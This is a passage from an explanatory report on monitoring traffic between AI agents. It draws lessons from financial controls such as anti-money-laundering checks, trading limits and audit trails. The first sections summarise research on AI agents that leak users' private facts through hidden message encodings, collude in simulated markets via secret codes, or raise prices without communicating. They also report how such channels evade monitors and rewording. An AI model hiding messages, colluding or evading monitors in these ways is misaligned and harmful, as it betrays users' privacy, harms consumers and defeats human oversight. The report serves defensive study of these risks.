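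All these calculations require an accurate description of innocent messages. Cachin points out that strings of random characters could hide a message perfectly if innocent prisoners normally sent such strings, but no warden would allow them. Innocent messages are harder for an airline to describe than for the warden, because agents' normal messages keep changing.

### Why a monitor also needs the private information

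*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that applies even to a monitor with a perfect description of innocent messages. In the paper's setup, an assistant on a user's device can read private emails and health records, and it sends routine requests to a cloud company's agent. The monitor reads every message leaving the device. It has an exact description of how an honest assistant behaves and how common each private fact is, but no record of which fact lay behind which message.

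Suppose 100 travellers use an assistant, half of them have a certain medical condition, and the assistant sends two kinds of message, A and B, equally often:

| | Honest assistant: A | Honest assistant: B | Leaking assistant: A | Leaking assistant: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers with the condition | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Travellers without it | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Total, which the monitor sees | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

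The monitor sees only the bottom row, which is the same for both assistants. But anyone who knows the leaking assistant's rule can learn one bit of information from a single message, namely whether the traveller has the condition.

Pandey and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the monitor also knows which task each message serves and sees what the receiving agent does with it. The evidence is consistent with any leak from zero up to a maximum that depends on the task. The monitor can rule out an additional leak only if every task has either just one message an honest assistant would send or just one private fact it could leak. More data wouldn't help, because the result holds even when the monitor knows the exact frequencies.

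A monitor that could match messages to health records could fill in the missing rows. The assistant's operator could run this check on the user's device, where the records already are, but an outside company would first have to get the records it was trying to protect. The check can still fail if the assistant and the receiving agent share a secret key.

### What the monitors caught in a test

Pandey and colleagues also ran an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small, freely downloadable model. It read invented incident reports and wrote short messages sending each incident to one of 16 destinations. The reports also contained a yes-or-no fact that the task didn't require. The researchers altered the sender so that its messages carried this fact, and a program given the encoding rule recovered it in all 8,192 test rounds. The altered sender still chose the right destination 98.60 percent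 of the time, compared with 98.90 percent for the version that didn't send the extra fact.

Each monitor's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen leaking message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | Score on one message | Score on 16 messages together |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: checks structure, characters or unusual wording | 0.49 to 0.50 | Not reported |
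| Informed: knows the rule for hiding the fact | 0.645 | 0.972 |
| Informed, against a sender that keeps the honest pattern | 0.504 | 0.540 |

The generic monitors did no better than chance. The informed monitor ranked about 65 of every 100 pairs correctly, close to the maximum of 67.1 that Pandey and colleagues calculate for any monitor judging a single message. Each message provides only weak evidence, but the combined evidence from 16 messages nearly always gives the correct answer.

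The score of 0.972 overstates how well the monitor would work in practice. At the chosen alarm threshold, the informed monitor caught 36 of 64 leaking sets of messages and wrongly flagged one of 64 honest sets. If leaks are rare, that false-positive rate of about 1.6 percent is high enough for false alarms to far outnumber real ones. A real monitor would also seldom have the rule in advance.

The honest model's carelessness made the informed monitor's task somewhat easier. The instructions prohibited revealing the unneeded details, but 18.8 percent of honest messages mentioned at least one. Pandey and colleagues prove that the detectable change is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the private fact, when that fact is equally likely to be true or false and honest messages are equally likely to match it or not. A more discreet assistant would therefore be harder to monitor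 for this kind of leak.

The sender in the last row of the table was built to send each destination the same pattern of messages as an honest sender would. It still passed on the private fact in 97.72 percent of rounds, and the informed monitor did little better than guessing. A monitor that knows the rule will notice within a few rounds if the sender keeps repeating the same fact, but the sender needs to leak a fact such as a diagnosis only once.

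The detection rates may not carry over to current agents because the model was small and the task was artificial, but the proofs don't depend on the model.

### Replacing free text with a fixed format

Pandey and colleagues instead propose leaving no room for a hidden message. In their test, a converter between the two agents extracted the destination from each message and forwarded only a standard text for that destination. With 16 destinations and one text for rejected messages, only 17 different messages could get through. The receiving agent made the same decision with and without the converter in all 57,344 comparisons. With the converter in place, the program that had previously recovered the private fact every time was right 49.95 percent of the time, no better than chance.

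This works because the right destination depends only on the incident, so a sender that chooses correctly forwards the same message whatever the private fact is. The sender can leak the fact only by choosing a wrong destination, and it chose wrongly in 1.40 percent of rounds. For a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false, Pandey and colleagues prove that the leak is at most twice the error rate, or 2 × 0.014 = 0.028 bits per message. Even the best possible decoder would guess the fact correctly at most 51.4 percent of the time. The bound holds even if the agents share a secret key, and leaking more would require the sender to make more mistakes.

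A booking form with separate fields, which protects an airline from manipulated orders, could also limit hidden messages. It would limit them less when several answers are acceptable. If 16 flights suit the traveller equally well, the assistant's choice among them could carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits of hidden information, even if every field is valid. The assistant's operator could prevent this with a fixed rule for ties, such as always choosing the cheapest flight and, if prices match, the earliest.

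The main drawback is reduced flexibility. A traveller with an unusual wheelchair battery may need to explain something the form's designers never thought of, and two agents can't negotiate terms that have no field. A comments box would solve this, but would again leave room for hidden messages. The proof doesn't cover receiving agents that need free text. It also covers only what a message contains, so the converter would need separate rules for when messages go out and how many the sender may send.

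Someone trustworthy also has to run the converter. An assistant's operator could use one to protect its users from a hijacked assistant, and a booking marketplace could require its members to use one. But two colluding companies would have no reason to install one.

### Watching how the recipient reacts

For traffic that needs free text, *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the recipient's behavior instead of the message. If the exact wording carries a code, rewording the message should change the intended partner's behavior but not that of an outsider who doesn't know the code.

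Denamganaï used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the model DeepSeek v4-flash. In some markets, one seller's wording secretly told a partner whether to keep or lower its price. The test runs on saved records:

1. The tester takes a saved prompt in which the partner received the seller's message.
2. The tester runs the partner's model repeatedly on that prompt, with the original message and with a reworded version, and records whether it raises, holds, lowers or withdraws its price.
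3. The tester does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model without the partner's private instructions and notes.
4. For each of them, the tester measures how much the rewording changed the choices, from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different choices, and corrects for random variation.
5. The result is the partner's change minus the outsider's.

Each row of the table comes from ten markets and 40 replayed turns. The last column gives the results of a conventional monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, that read all the sellers' messages.

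| Market | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets the message monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated plans | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Secret code, stated plan agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
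| Secret code, stated plan contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 (same markets as the row above) |

The replay test clearly separated the markets with a code from those without one. The message monitor didn't, and it flagged the fewest markets when the code was the only signal. When it read only the messages of the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets. Some of its nine alarms in markets without collusion may be reasonable, because the sellers there talked openly about minimum prices, and a competition authority might object to that too.

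The replay test was run under favorable conditions. Denamganaï designed the code and scripted the messages that carried it, and the agents didn't know about the test. The test would miss a code carried by a message's meaning, because such a code survives rewording.

The test also requires the partner's saved prompts and the ability to rerun its model. In this case, an auditor with those prompts could have read the code directly, because it was in the partner's instructions. The partner's notes also mentioned it in all 40 turns sampled from the markets with only the code. The test would be more valuable for codes that agents learned without anyone writing them down, but Denamganaï doesn't consider it ready for those. If both copies of the model had learned the code in training, the outsider would react too, and the difference would shrink.

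An airline couldn't run this test on a booking agency's agent without the agency's cooperation. The agency could run it, and so could an auditor with access to the agency's records and model.

A gateway could also try to destroy hidden codes by rewording every message before delivery. Denamganaï reviews earlier work on this defense. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) found that rewording limited the hiding schemes they had built to about three bits per kilobyte of text, which would still be enough to identify one of eight suppliers. Mathew and colleagues (2025) found that strategies optimized against rewording could still deliver a single bit more than 90 percent of the time. Rewording can also damage honest messages. In Denamganaï's later markets, an AI checker judged that 9 of 160 reworded messages had changed in meaning, an error rate that few companies would accept for orders and payments.

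### Detectors that read a model's internals

A probe is a small program trained to recognize patterns in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents were secretly colluding, then tried them on a blackjack game in which agents cooperated through hidden signals. On each of the four freely downloadable models they tested, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. AI monitors that read the transcripts but had no examples of the signals failed to tell colluding games from honest ones.

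The probes did less well when agents had started colluding without being told to. In one set of 229 such episodes, the agents put their coordination into words in only two, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have found very little evidence of it.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) offers an explanation for the near-perfect scores. In earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. The best probe they trained scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing. Part of that drop may come from giving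 the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

Recognizing the instruction is of little use to an operator that can already read it in its agents' prompts. To detect the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose, and trained a probe on their choices. This probe scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. With the full text and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 45 percent of attempts before the committee voted, compared with 25 percent for the best monitor that read only the public discussion. Activations therefore contain extra evidence, but much less than the earlier scores suggested.

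An airline can't read the activations of a booking agency's agent. The agency may not be able to either, because companies that rent a model from an AI company usually get only its output. The AI company running the model can read them, and if both suspected agents used its models, it could examine their activations together. If the agents used models from different AI companies, nobody would have access to both sets of activations.

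### Coordination that needs no messages

Agents can also keep prices high without sending each other messages. Suppose two airlines each sell 100 seats a day at $500, and each seat costs $300 to provide, so each airline makes a daily profit of $20,000. If one airline's pricing agent cuts the fare to $450 and sells 160 seats, that airline makes $24,000 that day. But if the other airline matches the cut the next day and each then sells 105 seats, both make only $15,750. The first airline gains $4,000 for one day, then makes $4,250 less than before the cut every day after that. An agent that can see the competitor's public fares and expects this response will leave its own fare alone. If both agents reason this way, fares stay high without any agreement.

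In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets with a few sellers, without instructions to collude. One reason was concern about starting a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products avoided competing by specializing, dividing the market among themselves.

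*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls such results autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms reach prices above the competitive level though no one designed them to collude. Simpler learning programs did the same before language models were in use.

A detector for hidden messages can't find coordination that happens without messages. In Denamganaï's markets, the replay test gave a result near zero when the two sellers shared a reward but had no code. Evidence of this coordination has to come from prices and sales, which are closer to what market-abuse surveillance examines. High prices alone prove little, since higher fuel costs or a busy holiday can raise two airlines' fares at once.

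An airline can do more about its own agent than about a competitor's. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in an agent's instructions substantially changed how far prices rose above the competitive level. The airline could test different wordings of its pricing agent's instructions in a simulated market before using the agent, and reject those that push prices up.

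## What does financial transaction monitoring suggest?

Like the airline, banks and stock exchanges receive enormous numbers of automated messages from other organizations, and a small share of those messages do serious harm. Unlike most websites, they work under laws that specify who may take part, what a message must contain and who must report trouble.

Finance has two separate monitoring systems. Anti-money-laundering controls search payments for signs of crime, usually after the money has moved. Trading controls catch faulty or abusive orders, sometimes before they reach the market. Trading controls are easier to apply because an order's price and size are plain numbers, while a bank has to guess what a payment is for.

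### How a bank checks its customers

Money laundering means disguising where illegal money came from so that criminals can spend it. The main US law against it, the Bank Secrecy Act, dates from 1970. If the booking agency wants a bank account, know-your-customer rules require the bank to confirm that the company exists, identify the people who own or control it (its beneficial owners), and judge how likely it is to launder money.

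The bank asks about owners because criminals can hide behind shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. A 2016 leak from a Panamanian law firm showed how common and misused these companies are, according to Judge and Kashyap (2024) in *Anti-Money Laundering*. Congress therefore ordered a government database of company owners. But in August 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of these rules, ended the reporting requirement for US companies (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. In November, FinCEN proposed to make permanent an exemption that spares banks from repeating the owner check each time a company opens another account (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule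 to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026).

These checks depend on a licensed gatekeeper. A company can't easily move large sums without a bank or a registered money transmitter, and running an unregistered money business is a crime. Agent traffic has no such gatekeeper, even with Know Your Agent schemes, because anyone can run an agent and send requests to a website without opening an account anywhere. AI and cloud companies come closest, since they bill their customers and know something about them. Checks by these companies wouldn't cover someone who runs a downloadable model on a home computer. They also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face in July, when the AI company was itself the operator.

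Even in finance, criminals look for the businesses with the weakest checks. Judge and Kashyap describe how closer scrutiny of banks pushed money toward check cashers and money transmitters, which led Congress to tighten the rules for those businesses in 1994. They are still supervised much more loosely than banks. If a few large travel sites checked every operator carefully, dishonest ones would probably move to smaller sites in the same way.

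The legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for a company or other organization, would be easy to borrow from financial monitoring. It maps to the other identifiers used in payments and securities trades, according to *Project Aurora*, a report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. An operator could put its code in its key directory, so that an airline with a complaint about an agent would know which company to pursue. Anyone can copy a public code, so the operator would also need a signed credential tying the code to its key. The foundation that oversees the codes already offers such credentials. Most individuals have no code, so a hobbyist's agent would still be hard to trace.

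### Names that travel with the money

A payment often passes through several banks where the payer is not a customer. The travel rule requires each bank to pass the payer's details to the next. In the United States, it applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The sending bank must include the payer's name, address and account number, the amount, the date, and any information it has received about the payee.

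If agents had a similar rule, the airline would learn the name of the traveller who started the booking, even though it only dealt with the agency. But the rule would convey identity, not authority, so the airline would still need a delegation chain to learn about the $500 limit.

The travel rule works because payment messages have a standard field for each detail and a licensed institution at every step must fill it in. A bank can see that a name is missing and hold the payment. Neither MCP nor A2A requires companies to name the principal, so an airline that receives a request without a name can't tell whether somebody broke a rule. But requiring a name would give every company that handles the request the kind of personal identifier that Flanagan warns about.

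The rule has gaps. Criminals can split a payment into amounts below the threshold. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal that would have lowered the threshold for cross-border transfers and applied the requirements to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. A month earlier, it had dropped a 2020 proposal on self-custodied wallets, according to *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026). The owner of such a wallet holds its keys directly, so no bank or exchange handles the payment or collects names.

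### Almost five million reports a year

After the account is open, the bank's software monitors the payments. A simple rule might flag a customer who makes five cash deposits of $9,500 in a week, because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. More recent software scores each customer with a statistical model. An employee reviews the alert and, if there is no innocent explanation, sends FinCEN a suspicious-activity report, which the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about.

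US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Judge and Kashyap write that institutions filed just over 60,000 suspicious-activity reports in 1996, so the number has grown almost eighty-fold. Some of the growth comes from requiring more kinds of business to report, and some may come from better detection or more fraud.

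There is no official count of false alerts. The best public evidence is a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. In one year, 19 institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. A report can cover several alerts, so this doesn't mean exactly 96 percent of the alerts were false. The typical bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 percent of its reports. The survey is old and its sponsor wants lighter rules, but by Axelsson's base-rate argument, even a good detector would produce numbers like these.

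Banks also have a reason to report people they barely suspect. The law shields a bank that files a report and can punish one that doesn't. Suppose a report costs $100 in staff time, and not filing it carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $5 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500, so the bank saves money on average by filing, even if its staff think the customer is almost certainly innocent. Operators and websites would have the same incentive if a future law punished them for failing to report dangerous agents but not for filing needless reports. Whoever received the reports would then have to find the few that mattered.

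The reports do help investigators. FinCEN states that 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations opened by the US tax agency in fiscal 2025 began with a bank filing, and that 88.6 percent involved a main suspect who appeared in at least one filing. The second figure is weaker evidence than the first, because cash reports are so common that many suspects would appear in one anyway. The first figure suggests that filings more often add to a case than start one.

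Unlike agent operators, banks also have legal protection for sharing information with one another. More than 7,200 US institutions have registered to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. But only about 65,480 suspicious-activity reports mentioned this sharing in fiscal 2025, or 1.4 percent of the total. Some banks may share without mentioning it, though permission alone doesn't seem to make companies share much. Operators of AI agents would have worries similar to banks' about competitors and customers' privacy.

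### How much criminal money do the controls stop?

Financial transaction monitoring achieves very little when measured by money seized. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the controls affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes Pol's estimate that about $3 billion a year is intercepted out of $3 trillion, while compliance costs more than $300 billion. Pol concedes that the data are poor and the results aren't definitive. Judge and Kashyap cite higher estimates of the share caught, from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, and a survey that put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022.

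Judge and Kashyap also explain why the share of criminal money seized is a weak test. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so the denominator is largely a guess. A system that deterred almost all laundering would also have very little to seize.

Another reply to Pol is that controls can hurt criminals without intercepting their money. The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) uses figures from six Dutch investigations of brokers who smuggled drug money to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. A typical courier carried €300,000 in a suitcase. Fees for swapping small notes for large ones, couriers' pay, flights and other expenses came to 10 to 15 percent of the money, or €30,000 to €45,000. A bank transfer would have cost about 0.5 percent, or €1,500. The post calls the difference a tax that the controls impose on crime.

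This is a good argument for counting detours as well as seizures, but six cases can't show how common the detours are, and smugglers who used banks successfully wouldn't appear in these files. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the wider evidence and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but it also found that the system helps police pursue criminal enterprises. The lack of any rise in expense is compatible with the detours, since the controls can impose a cost on smugglers without that cost growing. Judge and Kashyap consider the system clearly better than having no rules but far from what it could be. On this evidence, the controls have some value, but nobody has shown that they are worth roughly $300 billion a year.

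Regulators mostly measured activity, which was part of the trouble. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, found that strong compliance didn't necessarily reduce crime. TD Bank's program looked adequate on paper while the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over a decade. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. A law that judged agent monitoring by the number of signed requests or incident reports could fail in the same way. A better test would be to plant attacks, as in the audit-log trial suggested earlier, and count how many the monitors caught.

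### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Suppose a small charity sends $2,000 a month to a clinic in a country at war. The bank earns a few dollars from the account and has to investigate an alert every month. Its cheapest way to comply with the rules is to close the account. The Regulatory Review describes work by legal scholar George Pavlidis, who finds that rigid rules lead institutions to drop higher-risk clients and burden nonprofit organizations. Judge and Kashyap see a three-way conflict among stopping laundering, protecting civil liberties and keeping financial services open to everyone, though they think the system could improve on all three before any trade-off becomes necessary.

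Websites have even less reason than banks to keep a doubtful customer. An airline that feared blame for outside agents could turn away every operator it didn't know. Bank customers also find it hard to contest being turned away, because suspicious-activity reports are secret. An agent-reporting system could keep a report secret during an investigation and still require the airline to tell an operator why it was blocked.

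US regulators are trying to change these incentives. Under proposals from 2026, banks would put more effort into high-risk customers, and supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures (the Federal Reserve's wording) instead of isolated ones. Under FinCEN's proposal, good use of AI and other advanced monitoring would also count in a bank's favor, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

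### Project Aurora: looking for patterns across banks

A launderer can spread money across so many banks that no single bank sees anything odd. Project Aurora, whose first phase ended in 2023, tested whether banks could find such schemes together without showing one another their customers' payments.

BIS couldn't use real payments, so it generated two months of artificial ones among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. Each record listed the payer, payee, amount, time, payment method, countries and institutions. BIS then added two kinds of laundering to the data. In one, the launderers split money from a starting account among layers of other accounts and then recombined it, with the total shrinking slightly at each step because the helpers kept a share. In the other, called smurfing, the launderers kept their deposits below the reporting threshold.

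The first test compared how many launderers a detector caught with data from one bank, one country or all the countries. When each bank used only its own data, fixed rules caught at most 25 percent of the launderers, and machine-learning models caught more than twice as many. The best model, a graph neural network, which learns from the links between accounts, caught about 80 percent when it had payment data from all six countries. A good part of the gain therefore came from better software, which a bank can install without sharing data.

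The second test added privacy protection. BIS first tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while it stays encrypted, but the encrypted records were too large to process. BIS then encrypted only the personal details and added random noise to the payment data, a method called local differential privacy. Some arrangements also used federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model.

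| Arrangement | What leaves each bank | Launderers found | Cut in false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate banks, fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | (baseline) |
| One pool per country | Protected payment records | About 60% | Close to the cross-border pool |
| One cross-border pool | Protected payment records | About 75% | About 80% |
| National pools that train a model together | Protected records within the country; only model changes cross borders | About 70% | Close to the cross-border pool |
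| Fully decentralized | Only model changes | Slightly under 70% | About 40% |

Privacy protection reduced the cross-border pool's performance by only about five percentage points. The fully decentralized version found nearly as many launderers but often missed how they were connected, and it produced far more false alerts than the pool.

The method would probably perform worse in practice than it did here. The models trained on labeled examples of the same two schemes they later had to find, every record was complete, and no launderer changed tactics to avoid detection. BIS also reports the cut in false alerts without saying how many remained. An 80 percent cut would reduce the airline's 10,000 false alerts to 2,000, still about twenty for every real one. On privacy, BIS warns that someone with the decryption key or outside information might identify people in the pool, and that model changes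 can leak data.

BIS and the Bank of England followed up with *Project Hertha* (2025), which looked at a whole payment system using as little data as possible. It helped find 12 percent more illicit accounts, again in artificial data. That is a much smaller gain than Aurora's, though the two projects measured different things. Live trials are only starting. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, has tested privacy-protected sharing of fraud intelligence with 13 institutions, according to FF News' *Swift AI Innovation Creates Blueprint for Banks to Stop Fraud Faster*. BIS plans real-world tests in Aurora's second phase.

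Services could pool records of agent traffic in the same way. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four other services during the July incident, and pooled records might have linked those accounts. But payments are unusually easy to link. Both banks record the same amount moving between the same two accounts, and most of the money that enters a layer also leaves it. When the booking agency gets a request, it may send out no further requests or fifty, all worded differently, and nothing links them unless the companies pass on a trace identifier. Training a model would also require examples of past attacks, and few companies have published any.

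### Limits on orders before they reach the market

Trading firms' software can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to notice a mistake. The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, makes brokers responsible for stopping such mistakes. A broker that connects to an exchange, or lets a customer trade through its connection, must check every order automatically before the exchange gets it. The checks must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself and can't simply rely on the customer's.

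Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock-trading firms, showed what happens without a working limit. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight had since abandoned. When customers' orders arrived on the morning of August 1, 2012, the eighth server activated the old function. It kept sending orders because the code that should have stopped it had been moved years earlier.

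The system turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, leaving Knight with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these weren't set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

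The Market Access Rule was already in force. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

A spending limit is one of the easiest financial tools to copy because an agent's operator can set it at its own gateway without anyone else's cooperation. The operator would need to test that the gateway stops purchases over the limit, since Knight had a limit that its systems did not enforce.

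The rule's other half is harder to copy because websites accept requests from anyone. Exchanges accept orders only from their members, so the SEC can cover every order by regulating brokers. The airline could come closer to this by approving certain agencies, much as airlines have long accredited travel agents, then selling to outside agents only through those agencies and requiring them to check each order. However, outside agents could still get in through the airline's public website.

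### Circuit breakers

On May 6, 2010, US share indexes were already down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, then recovered most of that second drop almost as fast. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made during this flash crash at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments before. The SEC and the futures regulator traced the start of the crash to a large automated sale of stock-index futures. Those futures stopped falling after an exchange's software automatically paused trading in them for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

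US exchanges now have such pauses for individual shares. Shares in the largest companies generally can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

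A pause can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times across 471 shares and funds. Traders value a fund by the shares it holds, so halts in some shares made it harder to price the funds that owned them.

Circuit breakers depend on a number that everyone can see and a small group of exchanges that all stop at once, and agent traffic has neither. The airline could automatically pause purchases by outside agents when unpaid reservations reach ten times their usual level, which would avoid the 30 seconds a person might need to react. But other airlines would have no shared number to alert them. A marketplace that routes all its members' bookings could do more, since it could stop them all at once.

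### A record of every order

Regulators took almost five months to publish their reconstruction of the flash crash, partly because different firms kept the records in different formats. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report every step of an order to it, from placement to trade or cancellation. The database links these steps and gives each customer one code across all brokers, so an investigator can follow a trader who uses several brokers.

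This example shows that the kind of record missing from the disputed flight booking is technically possible but expensive to keep. In 2016, planners expected the central database to cost at most $55 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was almost $250 million. The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for dividing the costs, partly because the SEC had relied on an outdated cost analysis.

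The other dispute is about privacy. The original plan would have put investors' Social Security numbers, names, addresses and birth dates in one place. Critics called this mass surveillance of people who weren't suspected of wrongdoing, and warned that hackers would want the data. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers in 2020. In February 2025, it also stopped requiring brokers to report investors' names, addresses and birth years. Investigators can still follow a customer's code and ask the broker for the customer's identity, which takes longer but leaves the names with companies that already have them. Agent operators could do the same by putting a code for each user in the shared record and keeping the name in their own files.

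A trading order has a few fields with fixed meanings, and every firm that handles one answers to a regulator. But a shared record of agent traffic would have to store conversations, and many operators wouldn't be required to contribute to it.

### Looking for abuse in the pattern of orders

Exchanges and regulators also search order records for market abuse such as spoofing, which is illegal in the United States. For example, a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares at a good price places orders to buy 50,000. These orders make demand look high and push the price up. The trader then sells the 1,000 shares and cancels the buy orders. Surveillance software looks for big orders on one side of the market and a small trade on the other, followed by quick cancellations.

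Every order in that sequence is valid by itself. Honest trading firms can produce a similar pattern, because they cancel most of their orders as prices change, so investigators need other evidence of what the trader intended. Finding it can be slow. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing on the day of the flash crash nearly five years earlier. He pleaded guilty the next year.

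This approach suits the secret coordination that message monitors miss. If eight suppliers' agents took turns winning a purchasing platform's contracts, the platform could look for winners that rotate too regularly and losers that bid just above them. It has every bid as a number and knows which company made it. When independent airlines set public fares, an outsider can collect the fares but would need a competition authority's legal powers to get the sales and costs.

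### Payments that agents start

When an agent pays from a bank account or card, much of this system still applies. The bank has already checked the account's owner, and it monitors the account whether a person or a program starts the payment, though it often can't tell which. An agent that types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout page looks like the cardholder, but if it uses an unfamiliar device or buys in an odd pattern, the payment may look like fraud.

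Card networks are trying to make agents recognizable when they pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and gives them a token to use in place of the card number. The network and the bank can then see that an agent is paying, and can cancel the token without replacing the card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol followed in October 2025 and builds on Web Bot Auth, so a merchant can check a signature showing that the agent belongs to Visa's program. Signed payment mandates would also show what the user had allowed. Card networks can impose such rules because every bank and merchant that takes their cards has agreed by contract to follow them. Those contracts don't cover an agent that only reads pages or asks for records.

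Licensed intermediaries can also sometimes undo the damage. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN's program for recovering stolen funds received reports of more than $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got $95.5 million back. This works only while the money is still in an account that someone can freeze, so it would not help with copied data such as a medical record.

An agent that pays through x402 may hold its money in a self-custodied wallet, the kind FinCEN decided in October to leave alone. No bank has checked the owner of such a wallet. These payments usually use stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, and the largest issuers can freeze tokens at a given address. Authorities can therefore contact the issuer, but it may know nothing about the agent except its address.

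## Who can require monitoring across organizations and borders?

Banks check their customers because the law requires it, and merchants follow card networks' rules because they signed a contract. Nobody has that kind of power over all the traffic between AI agents. Instead, several kinds of organization each control a part of it:

| Who | What it can require | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
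| Operator | Signatures, logs, spending caps and shutdown for its own agents | Other companies' agents |
| Receiving organization | Proof of identity and authority before it acts on a request | Agents that look like ordinary visitors |
| Marketplace or platform | Common rules for its members, on pain of expulsion | Companies that deal with each other elsewhere |
| Cloud or AI company | Terms of use for customers who rent its computers or models | Agents that run on somebody else's machines |
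| Standards body | Nothing, though it can define a common format | Companies that choose not to adopt the format |
| State | Logs, reports, penalties and court orders | Companies and records outside its legal reach |

The operator has the most direct control over an agent but often has little reason to use it, because much of the benefit of containing the agent goes to others. A receiving organization has a reason to demand proof, but it may lose customers if it demands too much. A government can change the incentives of both, at least for companies it can reach.

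### Gaps that no existing organization can fill

Reid and colleagues work out who could act on each risk they examine. Inside a marketplace, the members can handle many problems by agreement. Their rules can require each company to sign records of what its agents did, report incidents to the other members and take part in joint tests. On the open internet nobody can impose such rules, which leaves several gaps:

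- No organization has the standing to issue and cancel identities for all agents. A platform can do this for its own agents, but has no reason to do it for anyone else's. Website encryption had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but none has taken on the job.
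- No single company can stop a fault that is spreading across several platforms. The companies would have to halt together, and they have no forum for arranging this and no clear legal protection if the halt disrupts someone's business.
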